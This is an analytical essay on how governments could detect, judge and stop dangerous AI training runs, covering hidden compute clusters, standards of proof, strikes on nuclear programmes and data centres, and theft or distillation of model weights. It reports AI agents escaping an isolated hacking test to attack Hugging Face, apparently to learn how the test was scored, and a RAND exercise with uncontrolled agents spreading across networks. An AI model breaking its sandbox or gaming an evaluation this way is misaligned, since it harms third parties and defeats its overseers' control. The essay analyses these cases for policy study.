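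A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and might occupy only 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plants to remove the heat, and these are conspicuous on a building of that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with under about 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a twelve-metre container.

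Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities above 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that this number comes from a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four facilities is a very small sample, and an intelligence agency may well do better. But the hidden cluster has only several thousand chips, which is below the 10,000-chip threshold.

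Finding a data centre also does not establish what it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories draw similarly steady power. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from satellite images and public records, warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. That warning concerns sites in the United States, where researchers can read the building permits.

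The purpose of a run is harder still to observe, because training a model, serving customers and simulating the weather may all look alike from outside the building. Algorithmic progress leaves almost no trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. A team that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute would appear in satellite images to be doing less work.

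American officials' reported beliefs about the Chinese company DeepSeek are a good example of partial knowledge. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relayed a report that the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in violation of American export controls. Officials thought a data centre in Inner Mongolia was full of these chips but were unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. If the report is right, they knew the company, the type of chip and the region, but could not have predicted from those facts how good V4 would be.

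A government that relied on public releases to assess a rival's AI would be judging the rival's previous model. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that a frontier capability usually exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and expects companies to become more secretive.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which people with relevant experience played the president's senior security advisers. They received intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold which it said amounted to such AI, and asked for government support. The participants found that they had to judge whether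 the technical claims were true before they could choose a response, and they wanted the government to be able to do this quickly. Those who thought that the first country to build such a system would keep a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses.

CNAS likewise wants the American government to define its intelligence needs on foreign AI, and IFP, another Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis. Both proposals are sensible, but better collection will help agencies assess hardware and staff more than capability.

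### How long a secret project could last

Researchers have said more about how large a secret project could be than about how soon someone would discover it. Koopmanschap and Barten give no time to detection, but they set a rough limit on size by counting chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be larger than that, and a single cluster is very unlikely to contain all the missing chips. They say nobody can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

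The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, has estimated how much AI compute China could divert in a scenario where it and the United States agree to slow down. A reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the main result. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments were competent, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips.

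The estimate is a modelling forecast, and the group says its members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also assumes that the United States has already put the scenario's monitoring policies in place, which it has not. Because "unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, the United States might become suspicious much earlier and then face the kind of decision Bush faced over al-Kibar.

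MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* is more confident about detecting training runs that are spread over many small sites to evade detection. MIRI, a research institute that advocates an international halt, thinks a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret. That claim assumes that an agreement is in force and governments are tracking chips, so it offers little reassurance about the present, when governments aren't tracking them.

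Even a small hidden cluster can finish a run quickly. At the speeds given in the first section, 9,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in a little over three days. A run a hundred times larger would take most of a year. If investigators needed six months to identify the cluster, they would have a good chance of interrupting the larger run but almost none of interrupting the smaller one. Identifying a hidden facility can take much longer than that. American officials said that construction of the al-Kibar reactor began in 2001, but they did not confirm what it was until 2007.

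The smaller a government's lead, the sooner it needs to find a secret project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two countries, one of which has less compute and is six months behind in capability. If the follower cheats, the leader has some time to respond because the follower first has to catch up. The leader has less time the closer the two countries are in compute, and none if they are equal in capability. So near equals would need more monitoring to trust each other. They would also feel the most pressure to act on a first suspicion before they had time to check it.

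### Finding out who is responsible

Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, becomes harder once AI agents are among the suspects. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which ten to sixteen players simulated a meeting of the US National Security Council. The researchers ran it four times with different people. The players first had to advise the president on a massive cyberattack whose source the government could not identify. After about a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals were responsible and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

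The players preferred incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. A president who blamed China might retaliate against it, but one who blamed runaway agents would need China's help to remove them from Chinese networks. Smith and colleagues also report that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks, because its own view of the agents' behaviour would be limited. The week's delay was scripted, so the exercise doesn't estimate how long attribution would take, but it does show how much damage a wrong guess could do in the meantime.

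The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, provides one real measurement of how long it can take to identify who is responsible. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities and were supposed to have no contact with the outside world or with one another.

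METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated afterwards and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought these agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored. An outsider who saw only a coordinated intrusion by hundreds of attackers could easily have suspected a hostile state, and would have been wrong about the culprit, the motive and whether any person had ordered it.

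Nine days is quick, but the conditions were favourable. The developer was in the same country as the victim, had records of its agents' actions, and was willing to publish the result. If the agents had belonged to a company in a rival state, the American government would have depended on that company or its government to admit the mistake. They would be less likely to admit it if they expected retaliation. A state that wants honest answers after an AI accident therefore has a reason to promise in advance to treat a prompt admission differently from an attack.

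### How much proof, and who should check it

The lowest standard that a senior official is known to have proposed is 1%. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Cheney said in late 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. By that rule, the 2% probability assigned to the hidden cluster before analysts had found any signs would be enough to justify action, and acting on every cluster with that probability would mean acting against 49 innocent clusters for every guilty one.

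The International Court of Justice is much stricter. In 1988 an American warship struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. In 2003 the Court called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and ruled that this was not enough to justify the attack. The United States was responding to an explosion that had already happened, while a state acting preventively has only a forecast of harm.

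Domestic law offers standards between these two. The percentages in the table are rounded averages from a survey of American federal judges that C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982. The last column is a suggestion, with the proof required rising with the harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo.

| Standard | Judges' average | Where American courts use it | What it could support against an AI project |
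|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | A brief stop by the police | Questions, a request for inspection |
| Balance of probabilities | 55% | Most civil cases | A temporary halt to a company's run, a delay to a chip shipment |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | Lasting seizure of chips, sabotage |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | Criminal convictions | An armed strike |

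In the earlier example, one sign (16%) would not amount to reasonable suspicion. Two independent signs (62%) would be enough evidence for delaying a shipment but not for sabotage, and three (94%) would meet the strictest standard. How probable the threat must be before acting is worthwhile also depends on how harmful each mistake would be, so meeting the standard of evidence is necessary but does not by itself justify acting.

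A government planning a strike can reasonably be required to prove the present facts to a very high standard, including whether the cluster exists, who owns it and whether it is training a model. A forecast of loss of control cannot meet the strictest standard, because nobody can prove beyond reasonable doubt that an unfinished model will escape its developers, and by the time anyone could, it might be too late. For the forecast, the government should have to show that the danger is substantial, state its estimate as a number, and explain how it reached it. Otherwise, strong evidence about a building could make a guess about what is going on inside seem more credible than it is, which is the mistake that Bush avoided.

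A state's refusal to let inspectors into a hidden cluster is weak evidence of a forbidden run, although some people would put the burden of proof on the suspect because an innocent owner could simply let them in. Innocent states also refuse inspections, to protect commercial or military secrets or to keep a rival guessing. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after his capture that he had not wanted Iran to learn how weak Iraq was. If 95% of guilty states and 60% of innocent ones would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a forbidden run only from 2% to about 3%. Refusal would be much stronger evidence against a state that had accepted inspection under a treaty and then withdrew its consent.

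Whoever checks the evidence should be able to examine the original sources and should not benefit from a particular answer. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented Curveball's story to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council's members could not question Curveball. UN inspectors, who could check the story on the ground, visited the site Curveball had described within days of the speech and found nothing to support his account. The invasion still went ahead about five weeks later. An independent check is of little use if nobody has agreed beforehand that a negative result will change the decision.

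Most of the people best able to judge technical evidence about AI work for a few companies. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercise noted this and thought that the government might need partnerships with them. But an American company has an obvious interest in saying that a Chinese competitor's run is dangerous and that its own is not. A government could reduce this problem by using academics and its own specialists, asking several companies separately, and assigning one team to argue that the suspicion is false.

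A check by another country is more credible abroad, but allied agencies often share sources, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. The members of the agreement could give a joint technical body access to the raw evidence on the hidden cluster and ask it to report separately on the cluster's existence, ownership and use. Some governments would object that this exposes their spies and satellites. That is a fair reason to limit who sees the material, but it doesn't justify letting the agency that collected it be the only judge of what it means.

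## Whether stopping a training run would work

A government can stop a training run and still fail to keep the model from its developer, which may start again. Stopping the run achieves denial if the developer never acquires the capability it sought, and delay if the developer acquires it later, by anywhere from a few days to many years.

If an intervention only sets the developer back by a year, the same catastrophe could follow a year later. Anyone defending the intervention then has to explain what would happen during that year to make the catastrophe less likely. People who justify an intervention by the catastrophe it would prevent usually assume instead that it would stop the developer permanently.

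If the danger is misuse, governments could spend the year on vaccines and on fixing vulnerable software. If it is loss of control, researchers could look for safer methods, though this helps only if the developer adopts them. The danger that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage is harder to deal with. If the rival is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by a year, the attacker then leads by six months, and the rival has the same reason to attack that the attacker had. The delay makes both of them safer only if they use it to reach an agreement, which is harder after an attack.

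Pausing also has risks. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed compute keeps growing while a developer is paused, so the developer reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would have without the pause, and may pass through the most dangerous stages faster. Meanwhile, the models already in use continue to pose some risk every month. A pause has to produce enough safety research to make up for both effects.

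### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. He and Sarah Kreps, a fellow political scientist, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, they found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

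That finding makes it harder to tell whether attacks work. If attackers single out the governments they fear most, those governments may also be unusually determined to rebuild. A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed programmes would then make bombing look less effective than it is. With so few cases, examining what happened in each is more informative.

The most disputed case is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said in 2003 that the effort had grown after the raid from 400 people and $400 million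 to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza also made false claims about Iraq's later weapons, so his figures may well be exaggerated.

Amos Yadlin, a retired Israeli general who flew in the raid, takes the opposite view. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes his claim that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them, and calls it misleading at best. The claim is wrong about Iraq in the 1980s. A better argument for Yadlin's side is that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and might have had one if the reactor had survived.

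That argument depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor. If he would have begun a full weapons programme anyway, the raid delayed it by closing off the plutonium route. If he would have kept the project small and open to inspectors, the raid made matters worse. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that the weapons programme began after the raid favours the second possibility, although he might still have started one later without the raid.

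Bombing did not end Iraq's nuclear programme. When the 1991 Gulf War began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later uncovered more than twenty. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, concluded that the air campaign had "no more than inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for atomic weapons. Iraq lost the programme because its defeat in the war forced it to let inspectors dismantle the equipment. The inspections came close to denying Iraq the bomb, but they required years of access to its territory.

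Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor is the best example of a single strike that seems to have worked. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor. But Syria had relied on North Korean help to build it, and Syria's civil war began four years after the strike. A government with its own engineers, money and spare facilities would have been much better able to try again.

A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly distinguishes between attacking a research reactor that might one day contribute to a bomb and attacking a state that is already mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel. According to the brief, the first attack would probably cause a longer delay, because a state that depends on one imported facility loses most of its programme when it loses that facility, whereas an advanced state keeps its trained people and can build another. Frontier AI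 companies are clearly in the same position as the advanced state.

Sabotage by computer has a similar record. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around the end of 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at 18 months to two years. Some experts doubted this because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. The worm lost most of its value once Iran knew about it.

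In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. In July, the Pentagon said the delay was one to two years. International Atomic Energy Agency head Rafael Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

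These estimates differ partly because nobody outside Iran could establish what had survived. The agency calculated that just before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The strikes destroyed equipment, but Iran then suspended cooperation and inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was. By March 2026, the United States and Iran were fighting again.

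### What survives when a run stops

A training run is easier to resume than a wrecked enrichment plant is to rebuild, because much of what the developer needs can be stored at another site. Developers save copies of the partly trained model during training. They also keep the training code, the data and the knowledge of the people who designed the run.

Disabling a training site can delay a model without preventing it. Suppose a run needs 90 days on 30,000 chips and an attack disables the site on day 60. If the developer has a recent copy of the model and can find 15,000 chips elsewhere, the remaining 30 days of work will take 60, and the model will be a month late plus the time the move takes. If every copy is gone, the developer must start over, and the full run will take 180 days on 15,000 chips, making the model five months late.

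A government can stop a run more effectively when the company is on its own territory, because it can forbid the company to resume and send inspectors to check. It can then deny the company the model for as long as the order stands. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training is far less tied to a location than answering users' requests, which works better close to the users. A company with data centres abroad might therefore move its run to a country where the order has no force. Even if the order holds, a foreign competitor could still produce a similar model.

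### The attacks on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, in response to the American campaign Operation Epic Fury. Brookings reports that the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that debris from a downed drone hit a third in Bahrain. But Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence operations.

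The attacks caused outages across the region. About a month later, Iran named several American technology companies as possible military targets. It also threatened Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates, but did not carry out that threat.

This is good evidence that data centres are vulnerable to attack. Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings and air defences would reliably protect them against a sustained attack by cheap drones. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), by researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, predicts that the data centres that train and run military AI will become plausible targets. It compares them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

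The attacks are much weaker evidence that anyone could halt a training run this way. Neither Brookings nor Help Net Security reports that a run was under way at the damaged sites or that the attacks delayed any model. The outages hurt customers who needed immediate service, but a developer with a saved copy of its partly trained model could have resumed training elsewhere. Iran also struck sites in neighbouring states during a war, which is little evidence of whether a government would attack the mainland of a nuclear power to slow its AI research.

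### A model of destroyed compute

If destroying one site does little, an attacker might try to destroy most of a country's compute. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much this would delay each country.

The first of the analysis's four stages sets a target, which is the effective compute needed to train an AI of a given level, such as superintelligence. Effective compute depends on both hardware and software. If a better algorithm halves the number of operations needed to reach the same performance, a developer's effective compute doubles even if it buys no new chips.

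The next stage projects how many chips each country will have. It takes global growth from a published forecast by Romeo Dean and the division between countries and sites mainly from Epoch AI's data. China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack, because the analysis assumes that others will have closed some of its routes to foreign chips. The third stage uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, in which more compute leads to faster improvement in algorithms. Finally, the analysis removes the compute that an attack would destroy and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

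| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50–90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply | Factories that make advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both | A similar peak, which falls off more slowly as the attack comes later |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

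No attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years in any of these scenarios. Earlier attacks can cause longer delays, and the analysis suggests a rough general range of one to five years.

Destroying 90% of a country's compute achieves so little because, when compute is growing quickly, new chips soon outnumber the ones destroyed. Suppose a country has 10 million chips and its total doubles every year. An attack leaves it with 1 million, as many as it had more than three years earlier. But if its suppliers can still deliver the 10 million chips it had planned to add over the next year, it will then have 11 million instead of 20 million, and will be only about ten months behind. A year after that, it will have 31 million instead of 40 million, and the gap will be about four months. Stopping chip production for a year has a more lasting effect, because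 the country never makes up the missed year of growth.

The attacked country can also compensate for lost chips by reallocating the rest. In the analysis, its government takes nine-tenths of all surviving compute, gives it to the leading AI company, and has the company stop serving customers and use all its compute for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack.

Suppose, for example, that the leading company has 20% of the country's compute and uses half of it for research, the share that *Agreements Have a Clock* uses for a developer working at full speed. Its research then uses 10% of the national total. If an attack destroyed 90% of the country's compute and the government gave the company nine-tenths of what was left, all for research, the research would have 9% of the original total. It would have lost only a tenth of its compute, even though the public had lost most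 of its AI services.

A weaker attack could even speed up the research. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the American government into pooling the country's chips, leaving the leading company with more compute than before. But other fears might have led the government to pool the chips anyway, in which case the blockade would only have made it do so sooner.

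### How far to trust the three-year limit

The three-year limit depends heavily on how fast software improves. Suppose a country permanently loses 90% of its compute and has to make up the loss through better algorithms alone. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, this takes about two years. It takes one year if AI researchers raise the yearly gain to a factor of ten, and more than three if the chip shortage lowers it to a factor of two. The analysis assumes an intelligence explosion, which would make progress rapid near the end. Without one, a country that had lost most of its chips might be held back for much longer.

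*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule of thumb that equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which is a similar order of magnitude. This is only a rough check, since the rule describes ordinary competition in which both sides keep their data centres.

The analysis also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. If some improvements work well only in very large training runs, a country with few chips would benefit less from them, and the attack would delay that country longer than the analysis predicts.

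The assumptions about chip supply probably also make the estimated delays too short. The attacked country is assumed to keep to its original building plans whatever the cost. But according to the analysis itself, investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for new data centres that might be bombed, so the government would have to step in. New chips also need data centres to run in, and according to Brookings, getting power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. A government that seized its companies' chips would also need time to make thousands of scattered machines useful to a single developer.

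But the analysis makes the optimistic assumption that an attacker can find and destroy whatever share of compute the scenario requires. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that investigators would find every site, especially if the owner expected an attack. Even the known sites are numerous. Help Net Security reports an estimate that one of the largest American data centres runs the equivalent of 471,000 high-end processors, about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

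*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that there would be at least several dozen targets, including data centres on the mainland of a nuclear power. It considers such an attack enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more to destroy and less ability to reach it. China would also damage its own supply of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for MAIM partly on the claim that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Interrupting one run may be relatively easy, but these results suggest that holding back a large country for years would not be.

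The exact limit of three years is therefore not very reliable, and could be too high or too low. The prediction that the effect of bombing existing data centres would fade is more reliable, because it depends only on the chip supply continuing to grow and not on any theory of superintelligence.

A year of delay also does much less for safety if researchers spend it hiding their work from one another and working on weapons than if they can compare results. According to the analysis, an attacked state would probably move its projects into protected sites under military control and concentrate on capabilities that would defeat the next attack. Braut-Hegghammer found a similar response in Iraq.

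### The timing problem

An attack causes the most delay when it comes early, because most of the compute for the final model does not exist yet. An attack on chip production can affect only chips that have not been made. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year, then three years before it reaches superintelligence, seven-eighths of the chips it will have when it gets there are still unmade. That share falls to half one year before and to about 16% three months before.

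Three years before superintelligence, nobody can show that it is coming, who will build it or whether it will be dangerous. According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, attacks on the chip supply lose most of their effect around the time powerful models provide this evidence. A government that waited for proof would then have to attack data centres, and would gain a shorter delay.

There may be no good time for an armed strike. A government could not meet the previous section's standard of proof while a strike would be most effective, and by the time it could, a strike might gain only a few months. Some advocates of early action would argue that the standard should be lower when waiting would do so much harm, but a lower standard would permit a strike when a mistake is most likely.

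Milder measures partly avoid this problem. Export controls, like an attack on chip factories, limit future compute, so they also work best early. But a government needs less evidence to justify them because it can reverse them. The same is true of an agreement to slow the growth of compute, which would also remove the parties' incentive to hide what they have. Neither measure would stop a training run whose chips are already in place.

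A late intervention is most likely to cause a long delay if the target is the hidden cluster. Its several thousand chips may be most of what its owner has, and a state with no chip industry would find it hard to replace them if exporters cooperated. The rival in the first test case, by contrast, could resume its run in one of its many other data centres. So force is most likely to work against a state far from the frontier, whose run is also less likely to produce the most dangerous model. Even that state could respond as Iraq did, by starting again at smaller, better-hidden sites.

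## Stolen, copied and released model weights

A state that cannot finish its own training run may still get a similar model by copying someone else's. It can steal the weights, or download them if the developer publishes them in an open release. It can also use distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers.

A thief gets the whole model and can run it without the safeguards that the developer applies to customers. An open release gives everyone the same access with the developer's consent. A distiller sends the model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, without ever seeing the original weights. This takes chips and engineers, and the new model learns only the abilities that show in the answers.

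Companies and governments can prevent a theft of model weights, and sometimes interrupt one, but they cannot show afterwards that no copy is left. They can stop an open release only before publication. After publication, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, control their access or withdraw the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Distillation is slower and runs through the victim's own service, so the victim can cut it off partway. Once the new model exists, it has its own weights, so closing the distiller's accounts has no effect on it.

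Coercion is hard to justify against an open release, because nothing has been stolen and the release may do a lot of good. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack.

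But open release also takes options away from governments. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing. In the second turn of the exercise, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appears, and the players lose the leverage they had in the first turn because restricting FlowGPT can no longer keep the capability from criminals.

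### Documented cases

The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are distillation campaigns rather than thefts of weights. In early 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models. DeepSeek was among the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the developers from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

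The evidence against MiniMax seems the strongest. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, but that could still be useful. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model were enough to make much smaller models good at reasoning.

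Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the accusation, published counts and described its methods but did not publish the records. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. DeepSeek's researchers had denied a similar charge in 2025, when they published their work on R1 in *Nature*. They said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-generated text.

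In September 2026, three American security agencies accused the same companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Knowing about a campaign is much less serious than ordering one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

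The practice extends beyond China. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when developers use it on their own models, so its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Those violations justify closing accounts or suing, but they come nowhere near justifying the use of force.

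Distillation also seems to copy some abilities better than others. The American agencies say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable to train its Kimi K3 model. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a distiller with few good examples to learn from, whereas a thief with the original weights would not need them.

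### Why a stolen copy is never certainly gone

Inspectors can account for nuclear material because they can weigh it. After South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency could compare the amount of uranium that remained with the amount the country's plants had enriched.

Files are easy to copy, so investigators who seize a drive holding stolen weights cannot tell from it how many other copies exist. Server logs and confessions can make further copies seem unlikely, but investigators have no known total to check this evidence against.

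In other ways stolen weights are less useful than stolen plutonium. The thief needs chips to run them. The weights also go out of date sooner, since a remarkable model may be ordinary within a year, while plutonium remains usable in a bomb for decades. The victim also keeps the original and can use it to look for the same software flaws that the thief will look for.

### Before, during and after the theft

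Protecting the weights beforehand meets the criteria most easily, because the company does not have to know who might attack it and mainly has to spend money and accept slower research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, identified 38 kinds of attack and proposed five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers.

More recent evidence suggests that the leading companies are still well short of the top level. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. A company at level three can withstand conventional cyberattacks but is vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The ratings come from two unnamed people. Anthropic responded that defence against state-backed attackers needed more investment, and OpenAI that model security was one of its main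 priorities. Neither company disputed its rating in the responses ProtoThema reports.

A government that lets its companies leave powerful models within reach of foreign spies cannot easily claim, after a theft, that attacking the spies' computers is a last resort. Better security might have prevented the theft without harming anyone abroad.

Once a thief starts transferring the weights, the company can prevent the loss only by acting before the transfer finishes. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The company can cut the connection without knowing who is at the other end, and doing so harms almost nobody. It can also limit transfer speeds in advance. At one megabit per second, the same file would take about three months to send, which gives the company far longer to notice. Anthropic said in 2025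 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

Attacking the computer that receives the file is harder to justify, because it may belong to an innocent third party whom the thief has also hacked, and officials have only hours to find out. In RAND's exercise about a Chinese crash programme, Predd and colleagues found that the more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the American government's traditional processes. A theft in progress leaves even less time for those processes. A government that wants to be able to act should therefore decide beforehand who may give the order, and limit that authority to steps it can undo, such as blocking traffic.

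Once a thief has a copy of the weights, the danger may be as serious as before, but most of the other criteria become harder to meet. How soon harm could occur depends on the thief's plans, which investigators may not know. Investigators also need evidence of who has the weights and where. Each further copy makes preventive action less likely to succeed and reduces the amount of harm to others that could be justified.

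A government's purpose also needs more scrutiny. The September advisory cites a threat to American technological leadership, which is a commercial and strategic concern as well as a safety one. A government that wanted only to keep its companies ahead would not meet the purpose criterion, even if the stolen model was dangerous.

### What governments can still do after a theft

Keeping chips from a thief works however many copies of the weights exist, but it limits the scale of use more than it prevents use. AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and estimated that one long attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around a third of the way through, but a stolen model might get further, and even a small cluster could make many attempts at those prices. Denying chips is therefore more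 useful against someone who wants to run thousands of hacking agents than against a group that wants a few answers about a pathogen.

The harm that chip denial does to others depends on how widely it applies. Cloud companies can refuse a suspected customer without much effect on anyone else, whereas export controls on a whole country also affect its hospitals and universities. Bombing the data centre that runs a stolen model would be a crude form of chip denial, since it would destroy the chips but leave other copies of the weights intact.

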